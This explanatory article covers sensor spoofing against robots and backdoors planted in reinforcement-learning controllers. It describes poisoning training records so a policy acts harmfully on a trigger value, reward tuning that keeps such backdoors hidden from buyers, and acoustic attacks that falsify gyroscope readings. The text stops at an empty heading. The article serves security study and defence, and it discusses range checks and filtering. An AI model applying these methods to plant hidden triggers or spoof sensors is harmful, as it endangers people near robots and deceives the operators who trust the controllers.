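# Spoofed sensor readings as triggers for robot controllers

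## How false readings reach a robot's controller

A robot's sensors turn motion, force and distance into numbers, and its software turns those numbers into motor commands. Sensor spoofing means making a sensor, or the link that carries its data, deliver a false reading that the rest of the system accepts as real. Security researchers study how to do this to motion sensors, touch sensors and laser scanners. Machine-learning researchers, working mostly separately, have trained robot controllers to misbehave when one reading takes a chosen value, known as a trigger. It is much less settled whether an outsider could set off such a trigger by interfering with a sensor.

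False readings also occur without any attacker, and two Mars landers show what they can do once they are inside a controller.

### Two landers lost without an attacker

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never communicated from the surface. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of the first contact, because the lander could tip over if they kept running. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes the probable fault. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt made the sensors give a brief false contact signal.

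The software read each sensor 100 times a second and counted two contact readings in a row as a touchdown. It was supposed to ignore the sensors until the radar showed an altitude of 40 metres. It took no action before then, but it stored the false touchdown in memory and never cleared it. At 40 metres, about a minute after the legs unfolded, the software ran a health check that would have rejected any sensor still showing contact. The false signal had ended long before, so the sensor passed, the software treated the stored touchdown as real and the engines stopped. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. Engineers fixed the fault in the next lander's software with a single line that resets the stored value.

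The review board had no data from the descent, so it relied on the code and on ground tests. The false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two contact readings in a row, and one shorter than 10 never does. In each of two unfolding tests on a sister lander, in a chamber at Martian temperatures, at least one leg gave a signal that would have stopped the engines. The board concluded that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause. It could not rule out six other failures it considered plausible, and its account assumes that the lander was working properly when the powered descent began. Casani (2000), the board's chair, spoke in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* of compelling evidence and a complete lack of flight data to support it.

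Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on 19 October 2016 with its sensors in working order. When its parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks rotation and acceleration, could measure. The IMU set a flag to show that it had saturated, or reached the top of its range. While the flag was on, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was actually rocking back and forth about two and a half times a second. According to *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software was steering the lander as if it were nearly upside down.

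That error then caused the software to calculate the wrong height from a correct radar reading. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beams, and the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical to get the height. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres, for example, becomes a height of roughly minus 3.9 kilometres. The software compared the radar with the inertial data, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. However, its designers had expected only the radar to go wrong, and had decided to use it in any case because the lander could not land without it. The software did not check whether a negative height was possible. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), the computer released the parachute and fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of thirty.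 The lander fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

This inquiry's board could be much surer of the sequence of events, because Schiaparelli transmitted data during its descent and its mother ship relayed them. Later tests found no fault in the IMU, and the rotation calculated from the accelerometers agreed well with the gyroscopes' figure. The board was less certain why the lander had swung so hard. Its analysis showed that pulsing of the parachute, which the pre-flight simulations had left out, could explain the motion by itself. Tolker-Nielsen adds that the landing would probably have succeeded if the saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, as the project team had expected.

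In both landers, a brief false reading had a lasting effect because the software stored it, in one case as a recorded touchdown and in the other as part of an accumulated angle. An attacker who can disturb a sensor only for a moment would look for software that stores readings in this way.

### Once round the control loop

Most robots run the same cycle many times a second. It starts at the sensors:

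- An IMU contains gyroscopes, which measure the rate of rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration other than that of gravity. It does not measure orientation. Software works that out by adding up the rotation over time, so a constant error of one degree per second grows to 60 degrees in a minute.
- A force sensor measures how far some part of the robot bends or stretches under load. A tactile sensor does something similar over a patch of surface, often a fingertip, and gives the size, direction or location of the contact.
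- A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Distance is the speed of light multiplied by the delay, divided by two, so an error of ten billionths of a second moves a point by 1.5 metres. The result is a cloud of points in space.

Each of these devices takes its measurement indirectly, from a small internal effect such as the movement of a tiny mass on a chip, the bending of a strip or the arrival of a flash of light. Anything else that causes the same effect produces the same reading.

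Electronics and software then filter the signal, smoothing out changes too fast to be real motion. A state estimator, often a Kalman filter, combines the filtered readings into one estimate of the robot's position, orientation and speed. It predicts what each sensor should report, given the last estimate and the last command, and then corrects itself. For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, the correction is

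new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

where K, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the filter trusts the sensor. The difference in brackets is the residual, the quantity that many tests for false readings watch. Suppose that K is 0.2, the filter predicts a tilt of 2 degrees and a false reading gives 12. The estimate moves only to 4 degrees. If the reading stays at 12 and the filter expects no motion, the estimate passes 10 degrees within ten cycles. A single false reading thus loses most of its force here, while a sustained one gets through.

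The estimate goes to the controller. In a conventional controller, engineers write the rule, for instance that the motors should push against a tilt in proportion to its size. A policy is a learned function, usually a neural network, that does the same job. At each time step, it receives an observation, a list of numbers that describes the robot's situation, and returns an action. Some observations contain raw readings, others contain estimates, and many contain both.

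The motors carry out the action, the robot moves, and the sensors take new readings. Unlike a wrong label on a photograph, a false sensor reading makes the controller respond in a way that changes the readings that follow. If every reading on a two-wheeled balancing robot has 3 degrees of forward tilt added to it, the controller corrects until the reading is zero. The robot is then leaning 3 degrees backwards and must keep accelerating backwards to stay up. If the reading instead sticks at 3 degrees forward whatever the robot does, the controller keeps correcting until the robot falls.

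How long a robot can withstand false sensor readings depends on its build. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) notes that four-legged robots correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. He rates their tolerance of corrupted sensors as very low, with less than 50 milliseconds before they become unstable. He rates wheeled robots as able to last more than half a second or to degrade gracefully. These are one author's ratings, and the evidence about legged robots is limited. Of the roughly 130 sources in his survey, he counts only 15 as direct tests on four-legged robots, and more than half concern other systems, such as cars and drones.

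### Three routes from a false reading to a wrong action

The simplest attack feeds a false reading to an unmodified controller. The controller then responds as designed, as happened with both landers. The attacker needs to know roughly how the machine reacts to a sensor error and have enough influence over the sensor to cause one. The attack can only make the controller do what it would do if the reading were true, but that may include crashing.

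Learned policies are also vulnerable because a neural network can react sharply to small changes in its input, particularly in combinations that its training never covered. An attacker can therefore search for an adversarial perturbation. If π is the policy and o the observation, this is a set of changes δ, none larger than some small limit ε, for which π(o + δ) is a harmful action although π(o) was sensible. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, distinguish attackers who have the network's parameters, and can calculate which changes will do the most damage, from those who can only send it inputs and watch the outputs. Both kinds of attacker exploit a weakness that nobody planted. The perturbation that works usually depends on the current observation, and it often alters many numbers at once.

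A backdoor requires earlier access, because the attacker must interfere with training so that the finished policy contains a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the trigger appears. For example, the two-wheeled robot's policy might receive four numbers, and the attacker might pick a bumper force of 7.3 newtons as the trigger.

| | True observation | Trigger state |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
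| Tilt rate (degrees per second) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Forward speed (metres per second) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bumper force (newtons) | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Action of the backdoored policy | Correct the tilt and roll on | Reverse at full speed |

During training in simulation, the attacker occasionally writes 7.3 into the fourth place and gives the policy a high reward for reversing at full speed. The ordinary rewards apply the rest of the time, so the policy also learns to balance and drive well, and a buyer who tests it on ordinary tasks sees a good controller. The trigger is the same in every situation, so nobody has to compute anything on the day of the attack. Researchers have built this kind of backdoor into a simulated lander, with a leg-contact reading as the trigger.

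Real knocks will sometimes produce a force near 7.3 newtons. If the policy reverses for anything between 5 and 10 newtons, the trigger is easy to deliver but will also go off by accident, perhaps while the buyer is still testing. Narrowing the range to between 7.2 and 7.4 newtons makes accidents rarer but requires the attacker to control the sensor precisely. A force of 500 newtons would almost never occur by chance, but the bumper may be unable to report it.

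*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, likewise lists sensor attacks, adversarial attacks and backdoors as separate threats to a robot's perception. The distinction matters when weighing evidence, because evidence of one threat may not establish another. If a drone crashes because sound has disturbed its gyroscope, the crash shows that an unmodified controller can fail, but it does not show whether the same sound could produce the one value that would trigger a backdoor.

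### Rewriting the number or changing the sensor

The table does not show how the 7.3 got there. The attacker may have access to software, either on the robot or on the network between a sensor and the computer, and change the number after the sensor has reported it. Li and colleagues cite an attack that intercepts camera images before the operating system processes them. In a simulation everyone has such access, because each reading is a variable in a program. The other possibility is signal injection, in which the attacker uses sound, light, magnetism or radio waves to affect the sensor without access to the software.

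Surveys draw this distinction differently. Xing and colleagues class adversarial attacks as digital and sensor spoofing as physical, which ties each method to one kind of access. Li and colleagues divide adversarial attacks into digital and physical ones. Their scheme is more useful here because an attacker could in principle pursue any of the three routes with either kind of access.

An attack that works in software may not work from outside the robot. Software can set the bumper force to exactly 7.3 for a single time step and leave the other three numbers unchanged. A physical signal has to act through the sensor's mechanics and electronics, so it may be able to add noise or a steady offset but not set an exact value. It may also disturb neighbouring readings, as when a vibration affects several axes of an IMU at once, and the policy then receives an observation that differs from the trigger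 state used in training. If the policy receives a filtered estimate instead of the raw reading, the attacker has to sustain the false signal for many cycles, while the robot may already be moving away. The false reading also has to be consistent with the others. If the bumper registers a firm push while the speed stays constant, a check that compares the two could detect the mismatch.

Conversely, an experiment that shifts a gyroscope's output from across a room demonstrates a way to deliver false readings, but does not test whether a backdoored policy would respond to them. Only a test in which a physical signal acts on a real sensor feeding a backdoored policy would show whether the whole attack works on a given robot.

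Showing that an attack works with software access is limited evidence of danger, because an attacker who can rewrite any number inside a robot can often send commands straight to the motors and then has little use for a trigger. One exception is an intruder who controls only one sensor's data link. For most attackers, though, the appeal of a sensor-triggered backdoor depends on being able to trigger it from outside the robot.

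## Simulated robots trained to obey a false reading

The lander with a leg-contact trigger comes from two papers led by researchers at Zhejiang University in China. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed a way to plant backdoors in many kinds of control task. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how common training techniques strengthen or weaken such backdoors. They described four of their triggers as false readings from a force sensor, an IMU or a LiDAR. All the experiments in both papers ran in simulators.

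### One reading, one value and one action

A backdoor of this kind has three parts: the position d of one reading in the observation (counting from zero), the value v that the attacker writes there, and the target action a† that the policy should then take. Ma and colleagues call this combination a backdoor unit. One of their units is for Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a small craft has to land between two flags. The unit is (4, 3.14, fire main engine), so the policy should fire the main engine whenever reading 4 is 3.14.

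The trigger-state mapping F turns a true observation s into the trigger state by replacing that one number:

F(s)ⱼ = v if j = d, and sⱼ for every other position j

The attacker wants a policy π† that takes the target action a† in trigger states and otherwise behaves like the clean policy π. If the policy picks from a list of actions, the attacker tries to maximise the probability π†(a† | F(s)), averaged over observations s. For continuous motor commands, the attacker instead tries to minimise the average distance ‖π†(F(s)) − a†‖. For observations without the trigger, the attacker also tries to keep the action probabilities of π† as close as possible to those of π.

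Both papers use two scores. The attack success rate is the share of trigger states in which the policy gives the target action:

success rate = (number of trigger states where π†(F(s)) = a†) ÷ (number of trigger states tested)

With continuous commands, an output within a small distance of the target counts as a match. In most tasks this tolerance is 0.05. The other score, benign task performance, rescales the policy's ordinary score so that random play gives 0 and the target score for the task gives 1:

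task performance = (score − random score) ÷ (target score − random score)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. If random play scores −175 and the target is 200, a lander that scores 100 has a task performance of 0.73.

### How altered training records create the link

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. At each step, the training software stores a record of the observation, the action and the reward. The learning algorithm goes through these records and makes an action more likely where it earned more than expected. To plant the backdoor, the attacker alters a small share of them, as in this invented example:

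| | Original record | Altered, action replaced | Altered, action kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 4, angle (radians) | 0.10 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| The other seven readings | True values | True values | True values |
| Action | Do nothing | Fire main engine | Do nothing |
| Reward | 0.2 | +5 | −5 |

The attacker first writes the trigger value, 3.14, into the observation. In some of the altered records, the attacker also replaces the action with the target action. The attacker then sets the reward to +c if the action matches the target and −c otherwise, where c is the backdoor reward, here 5. The other seven readings vary across the altered records, but the trigger value is always 3.14, so the network learns to link that value with the main engine.

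The records with a negative reward are also necessary, because many learning algorithms score an action by how much better it did than the average action in the same situation. If every record with an angle of 3.14 carried a high reward, the network would learn that 3.14 is a good situation, whatever action the robot took.

Replacing the action matters most for robots with continuous commands, because an untrained policy hardly ever produces the target action by chance. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has six motors. If each motor received a random command between −1 and 1, all six would come within 0.05 of a target of 1 about once in four billion steps. When Ma and colleagues left out action replacement in *UNIDOOR*, the average success rate on three simulated robots fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

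The basic technique dates from *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to six Atari games. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen. The attacker gave a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for any other, and targeted attacks required altering as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The policies played as well as clean ones until the patch appeared, and then played badly. The patch did not affect clean policies. The attack also worked when the attacker could change only the observations and rewards and had to wait for the policy to choose the target action on its own.

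TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, soon built its own poisoned agents. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), its evaluation team had early successes, then mixed results with more elaborate designs, such as groups of agents that learn together.

### Why a fixed reward often fails

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that a fixed backdoor reward cannot work for every task, however large it is. In a trigger state, the target action earns c and any other action earns −c, but the policy also takes into account the rewards that follow. Let V be the expected total of those later rewards, and let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. The target action then pays better only if

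2c > γ × (V after the best other action − V after the target action)

Suppose that firing the wrong engine near the ground turns a landing worth 100 points into a crash worth −100, and that γ is 0.999. The right-hand side is then about 200, so c has to be about 100. With a reward of 1, the policy scores higher by ignoring the trigger and landing.

A large reward causes a different problem. If the attacker alters one record in 250 and c is 100, a policy that responds to the trigger earns an average bonus of 0.4 points per step. If it delays landing by 250 steps, it collects almost 90 extra points and loses only about 22 to discounting. It therefore learns to hover, which a buyer would notice. In one of the two small tasks in Rathbun and colleagues' proof, the bonus similarly makes a slow route to the finish earn more reward than the fast one.

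Rathbun and colleagues solve this by recalculating the reward for each altered record. In a trigger state, the reward is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, minus γ times the value of the next state. The subtraction cancels the value of everything that happens afterwards, so the total is 1 or 0. A second correction, to the record just before, makes reaching the trigger state worth exactly as much as reaching the true one. They proved that any policy that is optimal for the altered task always takes the target action in trigger states and is also optimal for the original task in all other states. The attacker does not know the true value of a state, but can estimate it after the episode ends by adding up the rewards that followed.

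This method reached a 100% success rate in all six simulated tasks, which included driving, robot navigation and stock trading, and the resulting policies earned at least 96.5% of the reward that clean policies earned. TrojDRL, which uses a fixed reward, reached 57% on a motorway merging task when run without forced actions. The proof assumes that trigger states never occur naturally, although according to the authors it is enough in practice for them to be rare. The altered rewards can also become very large, which might expose the attack to anyone checking for outliers.

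Ma and colleagues had the same difficulty in *UNIDOOR*. A fixed reward of 1 was too weak for Lunar Lander, where the attack success rate was only 0.41, though the craft landed almost as well as a clean one. The same reward was too strong for the half-cheetah, where the attack success rate was 0.95 but task performance fell to 0.66. In Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, a bonus of 10 points raised the attack success rate to almost 1 but halved the walker's performance.

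In Ma and colleagues' method, the attacker adjusts the reward during training. The attacker leaves the records alone until the policy has begun to learn its task, then tracks the backdoor's success rate and the policy's task performance, and raises the reward if the backdoor lags behind. Once the success rate has settled, the attacker repeatedly tries the midpoint between a reward that was too low and one that was too high. Across 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, single backdoors reached an average success rate of 0.85 and a task performance of 0.94, compared with 0.58 and 0.91 under the fixed reward of 1. When Ma and colleagues switched off the adjustment and kept the rest of the method, the success rate on the three robots fell to 0.01.

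### Adding the backdoor during or after training

Networks that train for a long time gradually lose some of their ability to learn, and developers use various techniques to prevent this. *Angel or Demon* mainly studies whether these techniques also affect backdoors. Ma and colleagues designed 47 backdoor tasks, some with several triggers at once, in nine simulations. They tried four attack methods, including TrojDRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, with each of seven training techniques and with none. They ran each case three times at each of two attack times, for a total of 9,024 runs, and added 5,640 more to test combinations of techniques. They altered at most 0.4% of the training records.

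The attacker either interferes while the developer trains the policy, or downloads a finished policy, trains the backdoor into it and republishes it. The table gives averages over the four attack methods, each used without any of the special training techniques.

| Tasks | Success rate, during training | Task performance, during training | Success rate, after training | Task performance, after training |
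|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classic control tasks | 0.698 | 0.971 | 0.736 | 1.000 |
| Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker | 0.608 | 0.965 | 0.234 | 1.000 |
| Three robots (hopper, reaching arm, half-cheetah) | 0.595 | 0.867 | 0.178 | 0.745 |

On the robots, a backdoor added after training succeeds less than a third as often as one added during training. Ma and colleagues explain that a trained network's weights are already fitted to the ordinary task, so the backdoor has to replace some of what the network has learned, whereas a new network learns both together.

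The attack became stronger with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training towards weights that can change slightly without much effect on the network's errors. With SAM, the attack's average success rate on the robots after training rose from 0.178 to 0.326, and task performance rose from 0.745 to 0.814. According to the paper, the rare trigger records pull on the weights unusually hard, and SAM amplifies that pull and then settles the backdoor where later training is less likely to erase it. The paper supports this with a proof that assumes, among other things, that all the trigger records pull the weights in one direction. It also suggests that abnormal sharpness during training could warn a defender of a backdoor.

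The outcomes behind the 0.178 average vary widely. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, TrojDRL reached a success rate of 0.785 after training, but task performance was 0.023, so the robot followed the trigger and could no longer hop. On the half-cheetah, no method exceeded 0.09. When Ma and colleagues combined SAM with two other techniques, TrojDRL reached about 0.9 on all three robots, with full task performance on two of them and 0.74 on the hopper. An attacker who retrains a downloaded policy can try several methods and publish the one that works, so the average understates what such an attacker could do.

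SleeperNets did much worse here than in its own paper, with a success rate of 0.49 on the robots during training and 0.10 afterwards. Its guarantee applies to the best possible policy for the altered task, which ordinary training may not find. Ma and colleagues also used the same SleeperNets settings in every task, although Rathbun and colleagues had warned that some tasks need more tuning.

The high figures for the classic control tasks are harder to interpret, because a clean policy may also take the target action. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. A negative angle means the pole is leaning left, and the correct response is to push left. Two of the four basic CartPole triggers are an angle of −0.42 and a rotation speed of −100, and the target action for both is to push left. A clean policy given either reading would probably do the same. Kiourti and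 colleagues compared their results with how often a clean policy took the target action, but the success rates in the two later papers include these cases. The problem is much smaller for tasks with continuous commands. In two further tasks with such commands, Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.000 for clean policies.

### The lander's crash

To show how much harm a backdoor could do, Ma and colleagues kept the trigger active throughout an episode. The lander's average score fell from 244 to −883, much worse than the −175 from random play. In the same experiment in *UNIDOOR*, the score fell from 238 to −859 and every landing failed.

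The target action in both cases was to fire the main engine. The trigger was an angle of 3.14 radians, which would mean the lander was upside down. Schiaparelli's software calculated a similar false orientation. The leg-contact trigger had a different target action, firing the right orientation engine, so Schiaparelli's crash is not evidence of what a false leg reading could do.

The lander was also an extreme case. In CartPole, the active backdoor cut the balancing time from 498 steps to 8, compared with 18 for random play. Eight steps are 0.16 seconds of simulated time, so a very short false signal would be enough to make the controller fail in that task. The pendulum and the two-legged walker did about as badly as random play. A policy that gives the same command at every step will usually fail, whatever the cause. The scores therefore show the effect of holding a false value for as long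 as necessary.

### Do the sensor labels fit the simulators?

Ma and colleagues illustrate their triggers with four examples. An attacker sets the lander's leg force sensor to 0, makes the walker's IMU report a rotation speed of 3.14, makes the hopper's IMU report a body angle of 5, or makes the half-cheetah's LiDAR report a horizontal speed of −5. Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker are tasks in OpenAI's Gym collection, and the hopper and half-cheetah come from the PyBullet physics simulator. Both projects publish the code that sets each value in the observation. The comparison below assumes the standard versions of the tasks.

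| Trigger | Sensor and quantity in the paper | Quantity in the simulator | Can it take this value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, reading 6 = 0 | Force sensor, left leg contact | Left leg contact, 1 or 0 | Yes, and it is 0 throughout normal flight |
| Walker, reading 0 = 3.14 | IMU, rotation speed of the body | Angle of the body in radians | Yes, if the walker is upside down |
| Hopper, reading 1 = 5 | IMU, angle of the body | Sine of the angle to the target | No, a sine lies between −1 and 1 |
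| Half-cheetah, reading 2 = −5 | LiDAR, horizontal speed | Cosine of the angle to the target | No, a cosine lies between −1 and 1 |

The lander's label is nearly right, although the simulator reports only whether the leg is touching the ground, not how hard. The value is a problem because reading 6 is already 0 until the left leg touches down, so writing 0 there changes nothing and F(s) equals s. The attacker could not switch the backdoor on or off during the flight. In training, the same observation would sometimes come with the reward for landing well and sometimes with the reward for firing the right engine. Rathbun and colleagues' proof requires that trigger states never, or only rarely, occur naturally, and this trigger is far from meeting that condition.

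The published results for this trigger are puzzling. *UNIDOOR* reports an average success rate of 0.913 and an average task performance of 0.960 over the lander's four single triggers. Neither score can exceed 1, so the leg trigger's success rate must have been at least 0.65 and its task performance at least 0.84. A lander that fired its right engine on two thirds of the steps in flight would be unlikely to land so well. Many of the tested steps may have come after touchdown, when the true reading is 1 and setting it to 0 does change the observation, but the averages don't show whether this happened. Mars Polar Lander had the opposite fault, a false contact signal during descent, so a trigger value of 1 would have been a closer parallel.

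The mistake about the walker may come from Gym's documentation, which calls the first reading "hull angle speed", although the code stores the angle. The difference matters for a physical attack because an IMU does not measure the angle directly, so an attacker could not simply set it to 3.14 radians (180 degrees). If the attacker faked a rotation of 90 degrees per second, the calculated angle would take two seconds to reach 180 degrees. During that time, the policy would try to correct for wrong angles that are not the trigger, and the walker might fall before the trigger appeared.

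The trigger values for the hopper and the half-cheetah are impossible, because they replace the sine and cosine of an angle, which always lie between −1 and 1. The values probably came from PyBullet's limits, which keep every number in these observations between −5 and 5. On a real robot, software would calculate the sine and cosine from the estimated heading, so no false sensor reading could make the result 5. The attacker would have to change the number after that calculation. A simple range check would catch the change, like the check for negative heights that Schiaparelli lacked.

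The LiDAR label has further problems. The simulated half-cheetah has no LiDAR, and its forward speed is in reading 3. With most LiDARs, software has to estimate a robot's speed by comparing successive scans. Bipedal Walker does include ten simulated LiDAR distances, but none of the triggers uses them. The paper's text also doesn't match its list of backdoor tasks. The text gives the half-cheetah's trigger as −5 and refers to task 41, but in the list, task 41 is for the hopper and the half-cheetah's trigger on reading 2 is +5.

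The four examples therefore give little support to the idea that an attacker could deliver these triggers physically. The measured success rates are unaffected, since a network can learn to respond to any number in its input, even one that no sensor could produce. Ma and colleagues support the idea of physical delivery with a single sentence, which states that earlier work has studied attacks on such sensors extensively. They cite Cao and colleagues (2019) on false LiDAR points in self-driving cars and Xu and colleagues (2023) on sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles.

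### Choosing the trigger by calculation

These values are typical of how researchers pick triggers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *TooBadRL* that most earlier attacks chose a reading arbitrarily or at random and used a value at the edge or in the middle of its permitted range. Gym's stated limits for the lander include 1.5 for horizontal position, 5 for speed and 3.14 for angle, and the triggers for those readings are exactly at a limit. Extreme values seldom occur by accident, but the lowest permitted value for leg contact is also the normal one, which may be how it became a trigger.

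Li and colleagues replaced these choices with calculations in three stages. First, they let the policy train normally until a statistical test showed no further improvement between two successive sets of scores. Next, they estimated how much each reading influenced the policy's output using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. This involved replacing different groups of readings with their average values and recording how the output changed. Finally, they adjusted the most influential reading in small steps to find the value that brought the output closest to the target action.

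With PPO, the learning algorithm that Ma and colleagues used in most of their tests, a careful choice of trigger helped in some tasks and made little difference in others. The gain was largest on the hopper, where *TooBadRL* reached a success rate of 0.98 and a task performance of 0.94, compared with 0.61 and 0.79 for UNIDOOR. TrojDRL matched *TooBadRL*'s success rate but reduced task performance to 0.61. On Lunar Lander, *TooBadRL* and UNIDOOR had almost the same success rates, at 0.87 and 0.86, and on the half-cheetah UNIDOOR was slightly ahead.

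The search allows any value within the simulator's limits, without checking whether a sensor could report it or whether someone outside the robot could produce it. An attacker may therefore be unable to produce a reading that strongly influences the policy.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which tested backdoors on a real wheeled robot, reports that earlier experiments mainly used Atari games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker has full control of the observations. *UNIDOOR* and *Angel or Demon* report no results for a reading that is only close to the trigger, such as 3.0 instead of 3.14, or for one accompanied by noise in the neighbouring readings, as might happen with a physical signal.

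## Sound and radio interference against motion sensors

Most research on falsifying motion readings from outside a device has used sound. In 2015, researchers could only shake a drone's gyroscope at random. By 2022, they could make a motionless sensor report a rotation speed of their choice, but doing this to a moving sensor remained much harder.

### Why sound moves a motion sensor

The IMUs in drones, phones and small robots are usually MEMS chips (micro-electro-mechanical systems), which have microscopic moving parts. A MEMS accelerometer contains a tiny mass held by springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind and stretches or squeezes the springs until they pull it along at the same rate:

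k × x = m × a

Here m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the springs and x the distance the mass has shifted. Electrodes next to the mass measure x as a change in capacitance, and the chip calculates a from x.

In a MEMS gyroscope, electronics keep a mass vibrating along one line. If the chip turns, the Coriolis force also pushes the mass sideways. This force equals 2 × m × v × ω, where m is the mass, v is its speed and ω is the rate of rotation. The chip measures the sideways shift and calculates ω from it.

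Sound consists of small, rapid pressure changes, and most sounds hardly move the mass. But a mass on a spring has a natural frequency. Sound close to that frequency pushes the mass in time with its swing, and this effect, called resonance, can build up a vibration large enough to register as motion. *KITE* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that gyroscopes typically resonate at pitches too high for people to hear, while most accelerometers respond to audible sound. People are therefore more likely to notice an attack on an accelerometer.

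### How a fast vibration becomes a slow reading

The mass vibrates thousands of times a second, far faster than any robot can rock or turn. The false signal becomes slow only because the chip takes readings at intervals, often just tens or hundreds of times a second. This effect is called aliasing, and the table shows it with invented numbers.

| Vibration (cycles per second) | Readings per second | Cycles between readings | Pattern in the readings |
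|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 | Constant value |
| 5,001 | 100 | 50.01 | Wave of 1 cycle per second |
| 5,000 | 100.01 | 49.995 | Wave of 0.5 cycles per second |

In the first row, the mass completes exactly 50 cycles between readings, so every reading catches it at the same point in its swing. The result looks like steady rotation or acceleration. Its size depends on where in the swing the readings happen to fall, and can be anything between the two extremes of the vibration. In the second row, each reading catches the mass a hundredth of a cycle later than the one before, and 100 readings trace out one slow wave. In general,

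apparent frequency = F − n × S

where F is the frequency of the vibration, S is the number of readings per second and n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. A negative result means that the wave runs backwards.

The third row shows why a constant false reading is hard to maintain. The sampling rate has drifted by only one part in 10,000, but the formula multiplies the drift by n, here 50, so the constant reading becomes a wave. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, derived this amplification and observed it in a phone's gyroscope. Gao and colleagues recorded the sampling rates of seven volunteers' phones for two weeks. The nominal rate was 50 readings a second, and the actual rates drifted within a range of 0.3.

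Software cannot filter out a slow false wave without also removing real motion at the same frequency, so the filter has to act on the electrical signal before the chip samples it. Tu and colleagues found that many sensors with such a filter are still vulnerable, possibly because it lets through frequencies that are too high.

### Noise that brought down a drone

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of 15 types of MEMS gyroscope with a speaker 10 centimetres away. Seven resonated, and their readings varied up to 31 times as much as in silence, although the chips were not moving. Some of the other eight may also be vulnerable, since the manufacturers' data sheets list natural frequencies for five of them and the tests may have missed some of those frequencies.

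The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above each gyroscope and played sound during flight. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software passed the raw readings to the controller without filtering or checking them, and the motor commands swung between their upper and lower limits. The other drone kept flying; its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, and a magnetometer also measured its heading.

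The sound made the readings noisy but gave no control over their value or direction. Son and colleagues calculated that a much louder source could bring down the first drone from about 37 metres away, but they did not test this.

The simplest defence is to muffle the sensor. When Son and colleagues placed sheets of common materials between the speaker and a gyroscope, the noise fell to about 24% and 16% of its former level on two axes, but only to 60% on the third. Tu and colleagues cite tests in which a 12-millimetre layer of fine metal cloth removed 65% to 90% of the noise. A layer that thick takes up a lot of room in a small device, and covering the sensor can trap heat or disturb other components.

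In *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023), Jeong, Kim and colleagues investigated why the noise makes drones crash. They fed simulated resonance into widely used flight software. In a pure simulation, the drone usually kept flying, but when they ran the same software on a real flight-control board, the drone crashed every time. The drone's control system responded only to signals below about 5 cycles per second, and a filter removed everything above 30 cycles per second. A false wave of 100 cycles per second should therefore have had no effect.

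The difference was in the timing of the readings. A vibration of 5,000 cycles per second completes a cycle in 200 microseconds, so a reading taken 50 microseconds late measures the mass a quarter of a cycle further on. If the delays vary between readings, the single false wave becomes noise at many frequencies, some low enough to pass the filter. In the simulation, timing errors of just over 80 microseconds were enough to crash the drone through its gyroscope, and 6 microseconds through its accelerometer. On a commercial drone, the interval between readings varied by about 103 microseconds.

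Jeong and colleagues then trained a neural network to reconstruct the true readings from the noisy ones. They placed a flight-control board on a table and played real sound at it from 10 centimetres. The network reduced the typical gyroscope error from 1.47 to 0.025 radians per second, and the accelerometer error from 2.36 to 0.94 metres per second squared. When they shook a board by hand and added the resonance in software, the network reduced the gyroscope error from 2.83 to 0.27. In their simulations, an error of 1.41 was enough to bring a drone down.

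The method needs no other sensors, but it has to process about a second of readings at a time, and the team trained a separate network for each axis of each sensor on each drone. It also treats the attack as noise, so it may fail to remove a smooth, steady false rotation, which looks much more like real motion.

### Pushing the reading in one direction

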